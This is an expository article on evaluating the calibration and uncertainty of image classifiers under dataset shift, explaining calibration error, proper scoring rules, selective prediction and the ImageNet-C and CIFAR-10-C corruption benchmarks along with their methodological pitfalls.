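# Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Under Dataset Shift: Corrupted, Naturally Shifted and Out-of-Category Test Sets

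## Calibration, dataset shift and how the two are measured

An image classifier gives a probability for each category on a fixed list and assigns the picture to the most probable one. That highest probability is its confidence. A hospital can send low-confidence scans to a physician, and a self-driving car can rely on its other sensors when confidence in the camera image is low. These uses depend on the classifier being calibrated, which means that its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 of every 100 answers given with 80% confidence are right.

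Developers usually check calibration on in-distribution data, meaning test images from the same source as the training images. In use, a classifier also receives images that differ from these, such as photos taken in fog or with a cheaper camera, scans from a different hospital, or images of objects that belong to none of its classes. Dataset shift is any such difference between the training data and the data the model is used on. Accuracy usually falls under shift, and the test sets described in the following sections measure whether confidence falls enough to match.

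There is no strong reason to expect that it will. A neural network first computes a raw score $z_k$ (a logit) for each of the $K$ categories and then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Training shapes the scores only where there are training images. Elsewhere they are extrapolated, and a large difference between two scores gives a probability close to 1 even if no data support it. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) illustrates this with a sketch of a two-category problem in which a point far from all the training data receives a probability of 1 for one category.

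### Three different demands

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, wrote that a model's predictions should ideally become more uncertain as the images drift further from the training data and accuracy drops, and that a model that was calibrated before the shift should stay calibrated. These are two separate properties, and users of selective systems usually want a third.

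The weakest requirement is that uncertainty increases under dataset shift. For example, average confidence should be lower on foggy pictures than on clear ones. Almost any drop in confidence meets this requirement, even one far too small to be useful.

If a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy before a shift, and its accuracy then falls by forty points, its confidence must also fall by about forty points for it to stay calibrated. But a calibrated classifier could report its average accuracy on foggy pictures as its confidence for every foggy picture, which wouldn't show which of those predictions are more likely to be right.

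Discrimination requires a classifier to be less confident on the individual images it gets wrong than on those it gets right. A classifier that gave 99.9% to all its right answers and 99% to all its wrong ones would discriminate perfectly, but it would be very badly calibrated if it made many mistakes. Meeting any of the three requirements does not guarantee accuracy. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) calls calibration "an orthogonal concern to accuracy", because a network can be accurate but miscalibrated, or calibrated but inaccurate.

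### Confidence, entropy and calibration error

Confidence is $\hat p = \max_k p_k$. The other common reading of uncertainty is entropy, which uses the whole list of probabilities:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one category has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ categories have equal probability. Predictions with the same confidence can differ in entropy. Suppose there are ten categories and the top one has 50%, so confidence is 50%. The entropy, in natural logarithms, is 0.69 if one other category has the remaining 50%, but 1.79 if the other nine share it equally.

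Perfect calibration, in the form most studies use, is the condition

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \hat p = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

This condition concerns only the top answer. A stricter version requires the probabilities of all the categories to match the observed frequencies. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) chose the top-answer version as the more practical one in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, and most of the literature does the same.

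No finite test set can show how often answers with a confidence of exactly 0.8137 are right, so researchers group the predictions into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) compares accuracy with mean confidence inside each bin and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of test images and $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used fifteen equal-width bins and found an ECE of 16.5% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The network was overconfident, meaning its confidence exceeded its accuracy. Their result made calibration a popular subject, although Minderer and colleagues later found that the best architectures of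 2021 were much better calibrated. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Wang (2023), in the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning*, describes a variant that puts an equal number of predictions in every bin, but estimates of ECE can be strongly biased whichever scheme one chooses.

A hypothetical example shows how the first two demands differ. A classifier has 90% accuracy and 92% mean confidence on clean images, but 50% accuracy and 75% mean confidence on strongly corrupted copies. Its uncertainty has grown, since mean confidence fell by 17 points, but accuracy fell by 40, so the gap between them widened from 2 points to 25. Mean confidence would have had to fall to 52% to keep the original gap.

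That gap requires no bins, only two averages, and the ECE can never be smaller than it. The reason is that positive and negative gaps cancel in an overall average but not in a sum of absolute values:

$$\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr| \;\ge\; \Bigl|\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)\Bigr| = \bigl|\text{accuracy} - \text{mean confidence}\bigr|$$

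The invented classifier therefore has an ECE of at least 25 points on the corrupted images and at least 2 on the clean ones. To see how the clean figure could be higher, suppose half the clean images receive 99% confidence and 93% of those answers are right, while the other half receive 85% confidence and 87% are right. Mean confidence is still 92% and accuracy is still 90%, but one bin is overconfident by 6 points and the other underconfident by 2, which makes an ECE of 4. The bound is exact only when the gaps in all bins are in the same direction. It is still useful because many papers report accuracy and mean confidence for a shifted test set without reporting an ECE.

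### Proper scoring rules, and why ECE is not one

A scoring rule gives a number to a set of predicted probabilities once the true answer is known. With scores where lower is better, a rule is strictly proper if nobody can get a better expected score than by giving the true probabilities. In symbols, if the true distribution over categories is $q$, then for every other forecast $p$

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\,S(q,y) < \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\,S(p,y)$$

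Two strictly proper rules dominate this literature. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) looks only at the probability given to the true category, and the Brier score measures the squared distance between the probabilities and the truth:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \qquad\qquad \text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(p_k(x_i) - \mathbf{1}[y_i = k]\bigr)^2$$

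Some papers, including those by Ovadia and colleagues and by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, also divide the Brier score by the number of categories. With ten categories, a score of 0.05 in one paper and 0.5 in another may therefore be the same result, so it is worth checking each paper's definition before comparing scores.

It takes one line to see that the Brier score is proper. If the true probabilities are $q_k$, the expected score of the forecast $p$ is

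$$\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2 + \sum_k q_k(1-q_k)$$

The second sum does not depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when $p$ equals $q$. NLL also splits into two such terms. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) calls the first term the divergence and the second the entropy, and each proper loss has its own version of both. For the Brier score these are the squared distance and the Gini index, and for NLL they are the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Shannon entropy.

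A useless classifier can have a perfect expected calibration error (ECE). If ten categories are equally common, a classifier that ignores the picture and gives 10% to each has 10% confidence and 10% accuracy, so its ECE is zero. The Brier score and negative log-likelihood (NLL) do penalize this classifier. Its Brier score is 0.9 and its NLL is 2.3, while a perfect forecast scores 0 on both. More generally, any classifier with constant confidence looks calibrated under ECE on a test set where its accuracy equals that confidence.

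One can split the Brier score into parts that show where it comes from. Let $\pi(p)$ stand for the actual frequencies of the categories among all images that received the forecast $p$, and $\bar\pi$ for the base rates, the frequencies over the whole test set. Then

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p - \pi(p)\rVert^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \pi(p) - \bar\pi\rVert^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_k \bar\pi_k(1-\bar\pi_k)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

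In the decomposition of the Brier score, reliability is the calibration error, so smaller is better. Resolution lowers the score when the classifier sorts images into groups whose true class frequencies differ from the base rates. The uncertainty term depends only on the labels. A classifier that always predicts the base rates has a reliability and a resolution of zero, so its score equals the uncertainty term. Corrupting a fixed set of test images doesn't change the labels or the uncertainty term, so any rise in the Brier score must come from worse reliability or lower resolution.

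Measuring only calibration error can favor a method that makes predictions worse. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a recalibration method that an earlier paper had ranked first by calibration error alone. The method treats each category separately, replaces its probabilities with the frequencies observed in bins, and does not rescale the results to add up to one. Averaged over seven networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, it cut the calibration component of the Brier score from 0.063 to 0.009, on a scale where the uncertainty term is 9. But it also cut resolution from 8.28 to 7.18, so the total Brier score worsened from 0.78 to 1.83, and accuracy fell from 95% to 89%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%. The method also showed a large calibration error under a stricter definition of calibration, which requires the whole list of probabilities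 to be right together.

Proper scores also have weaknesses. NLL has no upper limit, so a handful of images can dominate it. The loss for an image is 0.69 if the model gives the true category a probability of 50%, but 6.9 if the probability is 0.1%. The Brier score, in the form above, cannot exceed 2 for an image, and Ovadia and colleagues note that it is insensitive to the probabilities of rare events. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) argues that a model can get a low score through high accuracy rather than good calibration, and that two proper scores may rank the same models differently. This matters under shift, because a model with a better Brier score on blurred images may simply recognise more of them. It therefore makes sense to read a proper score alongside a calibration measure.

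### Finding the wrong answers

Discrimination needs measures of its own. The practical setting is selective prediction: the classifier answers when its confidence reaches a threshold $\tau$ and otherwise defers, for instance to a person. Coverage is the share of images it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{i : \hat p_i \ge \tau\}}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{i : \hat p_i \ge \tau \text{ and answer } i \text{ is wrong}\}}{\#\{i : \hat p_i \ge \tau\}}$$

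Gogulapati (2026) ran a small study on clean images in *ShiftGuard*, training one network on CIFAR-10 that got 7.1% of the test images wrong. He then used 1,000 labelled images to set a threshold on entropy, aiming for a certified error rate of at most 5%. With this threshold, the network classified 84.8% of the test images and got 2.05% of those wrong. The certificate assumes that future images come from the same source as the 1,000, so it no longer holds under dataset shift.

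Researchers compute the error-detection AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to avoid choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Gogulapati's network reached 0.923 with either confidence or entropy, but only 0.822 with a score based on distances between the network's internal features.

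To extend the invented example above, suppose two classifiers both have 50% accuracy and 75% mean confidence on the corrupted images. The flat classifier assigns 75% confidence to every image. The split classifier assigns 95% to half of the images, where it is right 90% of the time, and 55% to the rest, where it is right 10% of the time. The Brier score in the table treats confidence as the predicted probability of a single event, that the answer is right.

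| Invented example | Flat classifier | Split classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Mean confidence | 75% | 75% |
| ECE | 25 points | 25 points |
| Reliability | 0.0625 | 0.1025 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.16 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score of the confidence | 0.3125 | 0.1925 |
| Error-detection AUROC | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The two classifiers have the same ECE. The split classifier has the worse reliability term, because squaring gives more weight to its 45-point gap on the hard half. Yet a hospital could use only the split classifier, which answers half the images with a 10% error rate when the threshold is set at 90%. The flat classifier can only answer every image, with a 50% error rate, or answer none.

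AUROC also ignores how many errors a model makes. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) pointed this out in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. They also objected to evaluating selective classification with NLL and the Brier score, because both mix the ranking of answers with their calibration. They proposed a measure that averages, over all thresholds, the share of all images that are both wrong and accepted. Using it changed the ranking of confidence scores on five of their six data sets. AUROC should therefore always be reported with accuracy, particularly under shift, where accuracy changes so much.

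Discrimination can worsen as the shift grows. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* examined this on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on a cancer-detection task whose test images came from a different hospital.

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) reports that as the shift intensified, the accuracy-coverage curve fell further below the best possible curve for a model with the same overall accuracy. The images that remained after deferring the low-confidence ones were no longer mostly easy.

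### Four ways to change the probabilities

The test sets in the following sections mostly compare a plain network with a few standard remedies.

Temperature scaling requires the least computation of these methods. After training, one divides all the logits by a single number $T$ before the softmax, so that the probabilities become $\text{softmax}(z/T)$. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 84%, which falls to 63% with $T = 2$. The predicted category never changes, and Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, proved that a higher temperature always raises the entropy of a classifier's output, unless the output is already uniform. One chooses $T$ to minimise NLL on held-out labelled images. For the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% with this method. However, temperature scaling corrects an average over the held-out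 images. Mattei and Loureiro show that at the fitted temperature the NLL implied by the model's own probabilities equals the NLL observed on those images, but this equality need not hold on images from a different distribution.

Bayesian averaging starts from the fact that many different settings of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well. Instead of picking one setting $w$, it averages the predictions of all of them, each weighted by its posterior probability, that is, its probability given the training data $D$:

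$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

When plausible parameter settings disagree about an image, their average prediction spreads out and confidence drops. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, describe ordinary training as the crude case in which a single setting gets all the weight. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, explain that nobody can compute the integral for this average exactly except for the simplest networks. Practical methods therefore approximate the posterior or draw samples from it. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues point out that even the exact average would carry no guarantee under shift, because the model may be unable to represent the true relation between images and labels.

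Monte Carlo dropout is one such approximation. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of the network at each training step and normally stops when training ends. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on, run the same image through the network several times, and average the outputs. They derived this procedure as approximate Bayesian inference. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubted that interpretation when the dropout rate is not tuned on the training data, because a posterior has to depend on the data. They found it more natural to see dropout as an average over many networks that share weights.

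Deep ensembles apply that idea directly. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained several networks separately on the full training set, each from a different random start and with the images in a different order, and averaged their probabilities. They recommended using five networks. Suppose each of the five is 90% confident, three in "cat" and two in "dog", with the remaining 10% on the other animal. The average gives "cat" 58%. If all five agree, it stays at 90%. The hope is that networks agree on familiar images and disagree on strange ones. Five networks take five times the computation of one. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as Bayesian averaging. Wilson and Izmailov regard it as a good approximation to the integral, whereas *Position* (2026), an argument for sampling methods, treats ensembles as a strong baseline that validly approximates the posterior only in special cases.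 The dispute matters less for a test of calibration, which evaluates the probabilities themselves.

### Shifted images and images from no known category

Ovadia and colleagues distinguish two kinds of test data, and the measures above apply fully to only one of them.

In a shifted test set, the images look different from the training images, but every true label is still one of the classifier's classes. For example, a blurred photo of a dog is still labelled "dog". Each prediction is therefore right or wrong, so one can compute accuracy, ECE, both proper scores and the error-detection AUROC, and compare them with their values on clean images. Some shifted sets are made with software that adds noise or blur in graded steps, usually from severity 1 to severity 5. Others contain photographs that differ for natural reasons, such as a new location or a new instrument. Graded corruption has the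 advantage of keeping everything else constant. Natural shifts are closer to what a deployed system encounters, but they often change several things at once, including how common each category is.

Out-of-category data contain inputs that belong to none of the classifier's classes, such as a house number shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Every prediction on them is wrong, so a calibrated confidence would have to be zero. That is impossible, because the probabilities add up to one and the largest of $K$ probabilities cannot be smaller than $1/K$. The ECE on such data would just be the mean confidence. Researchers can still examine the level of uncertainty, so Ovadia and colleagues report histograms of confidence and entropy for these images. High entropy is desirable, but it must be high relative to the entropy on familiar images, since a classifier that gave every class equal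 probability on every image would have the highest possible entropy on both kinds.

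## ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C: test sets of corrupted images in five grades

ImageNet-C is a set of photographs that software has damaged in controlled ways, for example with noise, blur or artificial fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, together with CIFAR-10-C, a smaller set made from the CIFAR-10 test images. They wanted to measure how much accuracy classifiers lose on poor pictures. Their scores did not use confidence, and in a companion test they avoided predicted probabilities because networks differ in calibration. Researchers studying uncertainty later adopted both sets because graded damage makes it easy to check whether confidence falls along with accuracy.

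### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Hendrycks and Dietterich took its 50,000 validation images, which researchers keep out of training, and applied 15 corruptions to each at five severities. This gives 75 corrupted copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. They also added one corruption to each of four groups so that researchers could develop methods without using the test corruptions. The percentages below are the error rates of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, averaged over the five severities. Its error rate on clean images is 43.5%.

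| Group | Test corruptions | Extra corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian (88.6%), shot (89.4%), impulse (92.3%) | Speckle noise (84.5%) |
| Blur | Defocus (82.0%), frosted glass (82.6%), motion (78.6%), zoom (79.8%) | Gaussian blur (78.7%) |
| Weather | Snow (86.7%), frost (82.7%), fog (81.9%), brightness (56.5%) | Spatter (71.8%) |
| Digital | Contrast (85.3%), elastic stretching (64.6%), pixelation (71.8%), JPEG compression (60.7%) | Saturation (65.8%) |

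Gaussian noise imitates a photo taken in low light. The program adds an independent random number to every color value $x$ in the picture and cuts off results outside the permitted range:

$$x' = \text{clip}(x + \sigma_s\,\varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

The standard deviation $\sigma_s$ grows with the severity $s$. The contrast corruption deterministically moves every pixel value toward the image's mean $m$, so that $x' = m + c_s(x - m)$, and the factor $c_s$ shrinks as severity rises. At $c_s = 0$ the image would be uniform. For fog, the program generates a random cloud pattern and lays it over the image, more thickly at higher severities. Each image gets its own pattern because real fog also varies at a given density.

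CIFAR-10-C applies the same types of corruption to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. In the data release, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), the file for each corruption contains all of these images at each severity from 1 to 5. The images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so experiments on them take little compute. But the first version of the benchmark paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), warned that results on such small images do not predict robustness to corruption on larger ones.

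The number of variants differs between papers. Fifteen corruptions at five severities make 75. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, included the four extra corruptions, which makes 95, while Ovadia and colleagues used 16 corruptions, which makes 80. The choice hardly affects average difficulty. AlexNet's mean error is 78.9% over the 15 test corruptions and 78.1% over all 19. However, a study that tests on all 19 has none left for development.

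### The corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich score a network $f$ on a corruption $c$ by adding up its error rates $E$ over the five severities and dividing by the same sum for AlexNet:

$$\text{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. The division is meant to adjust for difficulty, since fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does. ResNet-50, a standard network with 50 layers, has an mCE of 76.7%. Its corruption error is 57% on brightness and 83% on impulse noise, which correspond to actual error rates of about 32% and 77%. As a side effect of the division, easy corruptions count for more. One extra percentage point of actual error on brightness raises the mCE 1.6 times as much as one on impulse noise.

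A network can also get a low mCE just by being more accurate on all images, including clean ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative corruption error, which subtracts the clean error rate from each term in the numerator and denominator. ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9% of clean images, so impulse noise lowers its accuracy by about 53 points, compared with 49 for AlexNet. Averaged over all corruptions, ResNet-50's relative score is 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100%. The relative score is more useful for work on uncertainty, because a calibrated network's confidence has to fall by as much as its accuracy does.

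Under the benchmark's rules, researchers should not train networks on the test corruptions, since this would make the networks look more robust than they are. Researchers who do so anyway should state it clearly. Training with other distortions or with ordinary cropping and mirroring is allowed.

### Does the label survive?

Researchers who use these sets to test uncertainty assume that corruption lowers accuracy but leaves the label unchanged. Nado and colleagues call this covariate shift, in which the distribution of images $p(x)$ changes but the probability of each label given the image, $p(y \mid x)$, does not. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, use the same term for CIFAR-10-C but add that they did not test whether $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same.

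Some of the mild grades cost almost no accuracy. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) gives accuracies at every severity of fog and contrast for two ordinary networks, one trained on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet:

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fog | 95 | 94.9 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 76.6 |
| CIFAR-10, contrast | 95 | 94.7 | 94.2 | 93.7 | 92.5 | 85.7 |
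| ImageNet, fog | 75.9 | 67.3 | 63.8 | 59.5 | 58.1 | 51.0 |
| ImageNet, contrast | 75.9 | 68.2 | 63.4 | 53.9 | 30.7 | 9.7 |

The CIFAR-10 network loses about one point of accuracy between clean images and severity 3 of either corruption. If it was calibrated on clean images, its confidence should barely change over this range, and a method that lowered its confidence by ten points would make it underconfident. So a steady rise in entropy from severity 1 to severity 5 is not in itself a good result.

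The strongest corruptions may hide the object. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the severity grades as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing". *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer the internal representations of image models, leaves out severity 5 because the object is often no longer visible.

People's performance gives some idea of when this happens. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) collected about 70,000 answers on corrupted images from 7,718 participants. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, and participants chose among 16 broad categories. The study covered 14 corruptions, nine of them from ImageNet-C. It measured damage on a scale from 0 (undamaged) to 1 (no visual information left), based on visual information fidelity, which estimates how much of the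 original's visual information remains.

Human accuracy fell slowly up to a turning point and then much faster. The turning point depended on the corruption, and for uniform noise it was about 0.8. Under Gaussian noise above 0.85, the three best networks were more accurate than people, so some information about the object must have remained in pictures that people could no longer recognize at a glance. We therefore can't tell from this experiment exactly where labels stop being recoverable. Participants had very little time, which made the task harder, but they didn't have to distinguish between ImageNet's many similar categories, such as dog breeds.

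A calibration test still makes sense on images that nobody can recognize, because each image keeps the label of its clean original and every answer is either right or wrong. If the corruption has removed every trace of the object, the best possible forecast on CIFAR-10 is 10% for each category, and a network that assigns 80% to one of them is overconfident. Accuracy is harder to interpret, because part of the drop in accuracy is unavoidable for any network.

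### Severity 3 is not a fixed amount of damage

The harm done at a given severity grade varies by corruption and dataset. On ImageNet, fog and contrast reduce accuracy about equally at severity 2, to 63.8% and 63.4%, but at severity 5 accuracy is 51.0% for fog and only 9.7% for contrast. On CIFAR-10, fog does more harm than contrast at severity 5. The steps between grades are also uneven within a single corruption. The ImageNet network's accuracy on fog falls by 1.4 points from severity 3 to 4 and by 7.1 points from 4 to 5.

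Shen and colleagues point out that the same brightening setting can make an object harder to see in a bright photo and easier to see in a dark one. For each type of corruption, they also divided their damage scale into 40 equal bins and counted how many contained at least 20 ImageNet-C images. The share ranged from 33% for motion and glass blur to 59% for brightness. Almost no images with Gaussian noise fell in the lower half of the scale. These gaps changed the ranking of some networks. For example, one network was more accurate than another on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise but less accurate when averaged over the whole range of damage.

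"ECE at severity 3" averages over corruptions that may lower accuracy by one point or by thirty. Plotting calibration error against the accuracy lost on each corrupted copy, or comparing methods one corruption at a time, is more informative.

### Some weaknesses count several times

Three of the 15 corruptions are noises and four are blurs. If a network that copes with one noise copes with all of them, an average over the 15 counts this single ability three times. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measured how often this happens. They define a network's robustness to a corruption, $R_c$, as its accuracy on the corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. To compare corruptions $c_1$ and $c_2$, they train three copies of a network: $m_1$ on images that include $c_1$, $m_2$ on images that include $c_2$, and a standard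 copy on clean images only. The overlapping score is

$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1} - R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2} - R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}} + \frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2} - R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1} - R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}\right)\right\}$$

Suppose the standard network keeps 40% of its accuracy under $c_2$, the network trained on $c_2$ keeps 90%, and the network trained on $c_1$ keeps 70%. Training on $c_1$ then gains 30 of the possible 50 points, so the first fraction is 0.6. The score is 1 if the corruptions are the same and 0 if training on either one does not help with the other.

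Laugros and colleagues found that the corruptions that damage fine texture (noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression) overlap substantially. They put the noises, blurs and pixelation in one group of eight and the other seven corruptions in another. They then compared a standard ResNet-50 with four versions trained on altered images. Stylized training adds copies of photographs in the style of paintings, AugMix blends several simple edits of a picture, ANT adds noise that a second network is trained to make difficult, and DeepAugment distorts a network's internal representation of the picture. They also tested a uniform border around the picture and a uniform square over part of it, two new corruptions that had no overlap with ImageNet-C.

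| Corruption error (%) | Noise, blur, pixelation | Other seven | Border | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Stylized | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All four methods improved more on the overlapping group. ANT gained 21 points on that group and 5 on the other seven. Three of the four methods did worse than the standard network on both new corruptions. So a good average on ImageNet-C can come largely from resistance to damaged texture.

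These results concern accuracy, and calibration errors may not overlap to the same degree. But accuracy directly affects the gap between confidence and accuracy, so calibration errors are unlikely to be independent across corruptions. A plot that summarizes calibration over 15 or 19 corruptions is therefore based on fewer independent observations than the number of corruptions suggests.

People also respond similarly to related corruptions. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, four kinds of noise had statistically indistinguishable effects on human accuracy, as did five kinds of blur. Heavy Gaussian and heavy uniform noise affected networks differently, so corruptions that affect people similarly aren't necessarily redundant for a network.

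### The files contain a second corruption

Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files, and they note that a picture with Gaussian noise therefore has slight JPEG damage as well. This damage can greatly reduce accuracy. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* describes a network trained with Gaussian noise that classified 57% of images correctly with severity 5 noise applied in memory, but only 10% on the released files. Its prediction for one picture changed from "space shuttle" with 99% confidence to "submarine" with 52%, although a person would struggle to see any difference between the two versions.

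Compression affects some networks more than others. Averaged over the five severities of Gaussian noise, it lowered the noise-trained network's accuracy by 27 points and an ordinary network's by only 4. It can also hide a weakness. At severity 5 of fog, the noise-trained network trailed the ordinary one by 11 points on the in-memory images but by less than 3 on the compressed files. Anyone comparing results from two papers therefore needs to know which version each used.

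The benchmark's documentation, copied on Ecosyste.ms, strongly recommends the files and gives a reasonable argument for them. Everyone who uses them tests on exactly the same images, whereas random noise differs each time a program generates it. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) treats the two versions as separate tests instead of choosing between them. CIFAR-10-C doesn't have the compression problem, because its files store uncompressed pixel values.

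### Training edits that resemble the test

Developers commonly augment their training data with edited copies of the images, such as shifted, rotated or recolored ones. The benchmark's rule excludes edits that are identical to a test corruption, but similar edits can have much the same effect. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) give an example in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. Overlaying several slightly shifted copies of a picture makes it look blurred, and networks trained on such pictures do better on motion blur even though their training data did not include the motion-blur corruption.

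To measure similarity, they ran images through a trained network before and after an edit and recorded the average change in its last hidden layer. They then measured the distance between a test corruption and the closest of 100,000 sampled training edits. Across 512 combinations of nine basic edits, a smaller distance went with lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. They used the closest edit instead of the average one because a few similar training examples are enough to keep error low. When they mixed impulse noise into the training images, error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy images was almost zero.

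Mintun and colleagues next built ImageNet-C̄, with ten corruptions chosen to be as dissimilar as possible from the original ones but equally hard for a network with ordinary training. That network's error was 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on the new set. Adding patches of Gaussian noise to training images reduced the error to 49.3% on ImageNet-C but only to 56.6% on the new set, so the method lost nearly all of its advantage. AugMix kept more of its advantage, with errors of 49.2% on ImageNet-C and 52.4% on the new set. Five networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation did not consistently perform worse on the new set, so it is unlikely to be simply harder.

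The four extra corruptions would not have revealed this problem, because Mintun and colleagues found them too similar to the test corruptions. A network can appear calibrated under shift when the corrupted images actually differ little from its training data. The same concern applies to networks trained on very large collections of web images, which may already include many noisy and blurred photos.

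### The same photographs on both sides

ImageNet-C contains corrupted copies of ImageNet's validation images, and CIFAR-10-C contains corrupted copies of the CIFAR-10 test images. Temperature scaling needs labelled clean images, and if a researcher takes them from the same validation or test set, the temperature will be fitted on images whose corrupted copies are used in the evaluation. Nado and colleagues did something similar in a side experiment, where they tuned one constant of their method on the clean test images and then evaluated it on the corrupted versions. Their main results used the default value.

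Temperature scaling fits only one parameter on thousands of images, too few to memorize any of them, so the leak is probably small. It could matter more for recalibration methods with many parameters. Nakai and colleagues avoided the leak by setting aside 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images for validation, and none of their main selection methods used the clean test images. On ImageNet, one can split the validation images by photograph, so that all 75 corrupted copies of a photograph are on the same side of the split as the original.

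Reusing the same photographs also limits the precision of the results. ImageNet-C has 3.75 million pictures, but they are made from only 50,000 photographs, and a photograph that is hard to classify when clean is likely to be hard in many of its corrupted copies. Error bars that treat all the pictures as independent will be too narrow.

### When the network sees a whole batch

A standard evaluation assumes that the network classifies each picture on its own. Nado and colleagues showed how much can change if it may use other test pictures as well. Many networks contain batch-normalization layers, which rescale an internal signal $x$ using its mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

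$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Normally the mean and variance come from training and stay fixed. Corruption pushes the signals outside their usual range, so the later layers receive values unlike those in training. Nado and colleagues instead recomputed the mean and variance from each batch of test images, which needs no labels or retraining. With this change, a ResNet-50 reached an mCE of 60.3%, compared with the 76.7% that Hendrycks and Dietterich reported for an ordinary one. Calibration also improved, and batches of about 100 images were enough for most of the gain.

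The benchmark helps here because every image in a batch has the same corruption at the same severity. When Nado and colleagues stored the statistics from the first batch of each corrupted set and reused them for the rest, the results were only slightly worse, so the benefit comes from information about the corruption in general. Mixing as many as 19 corruptions reduced the benefit but did not remove it.

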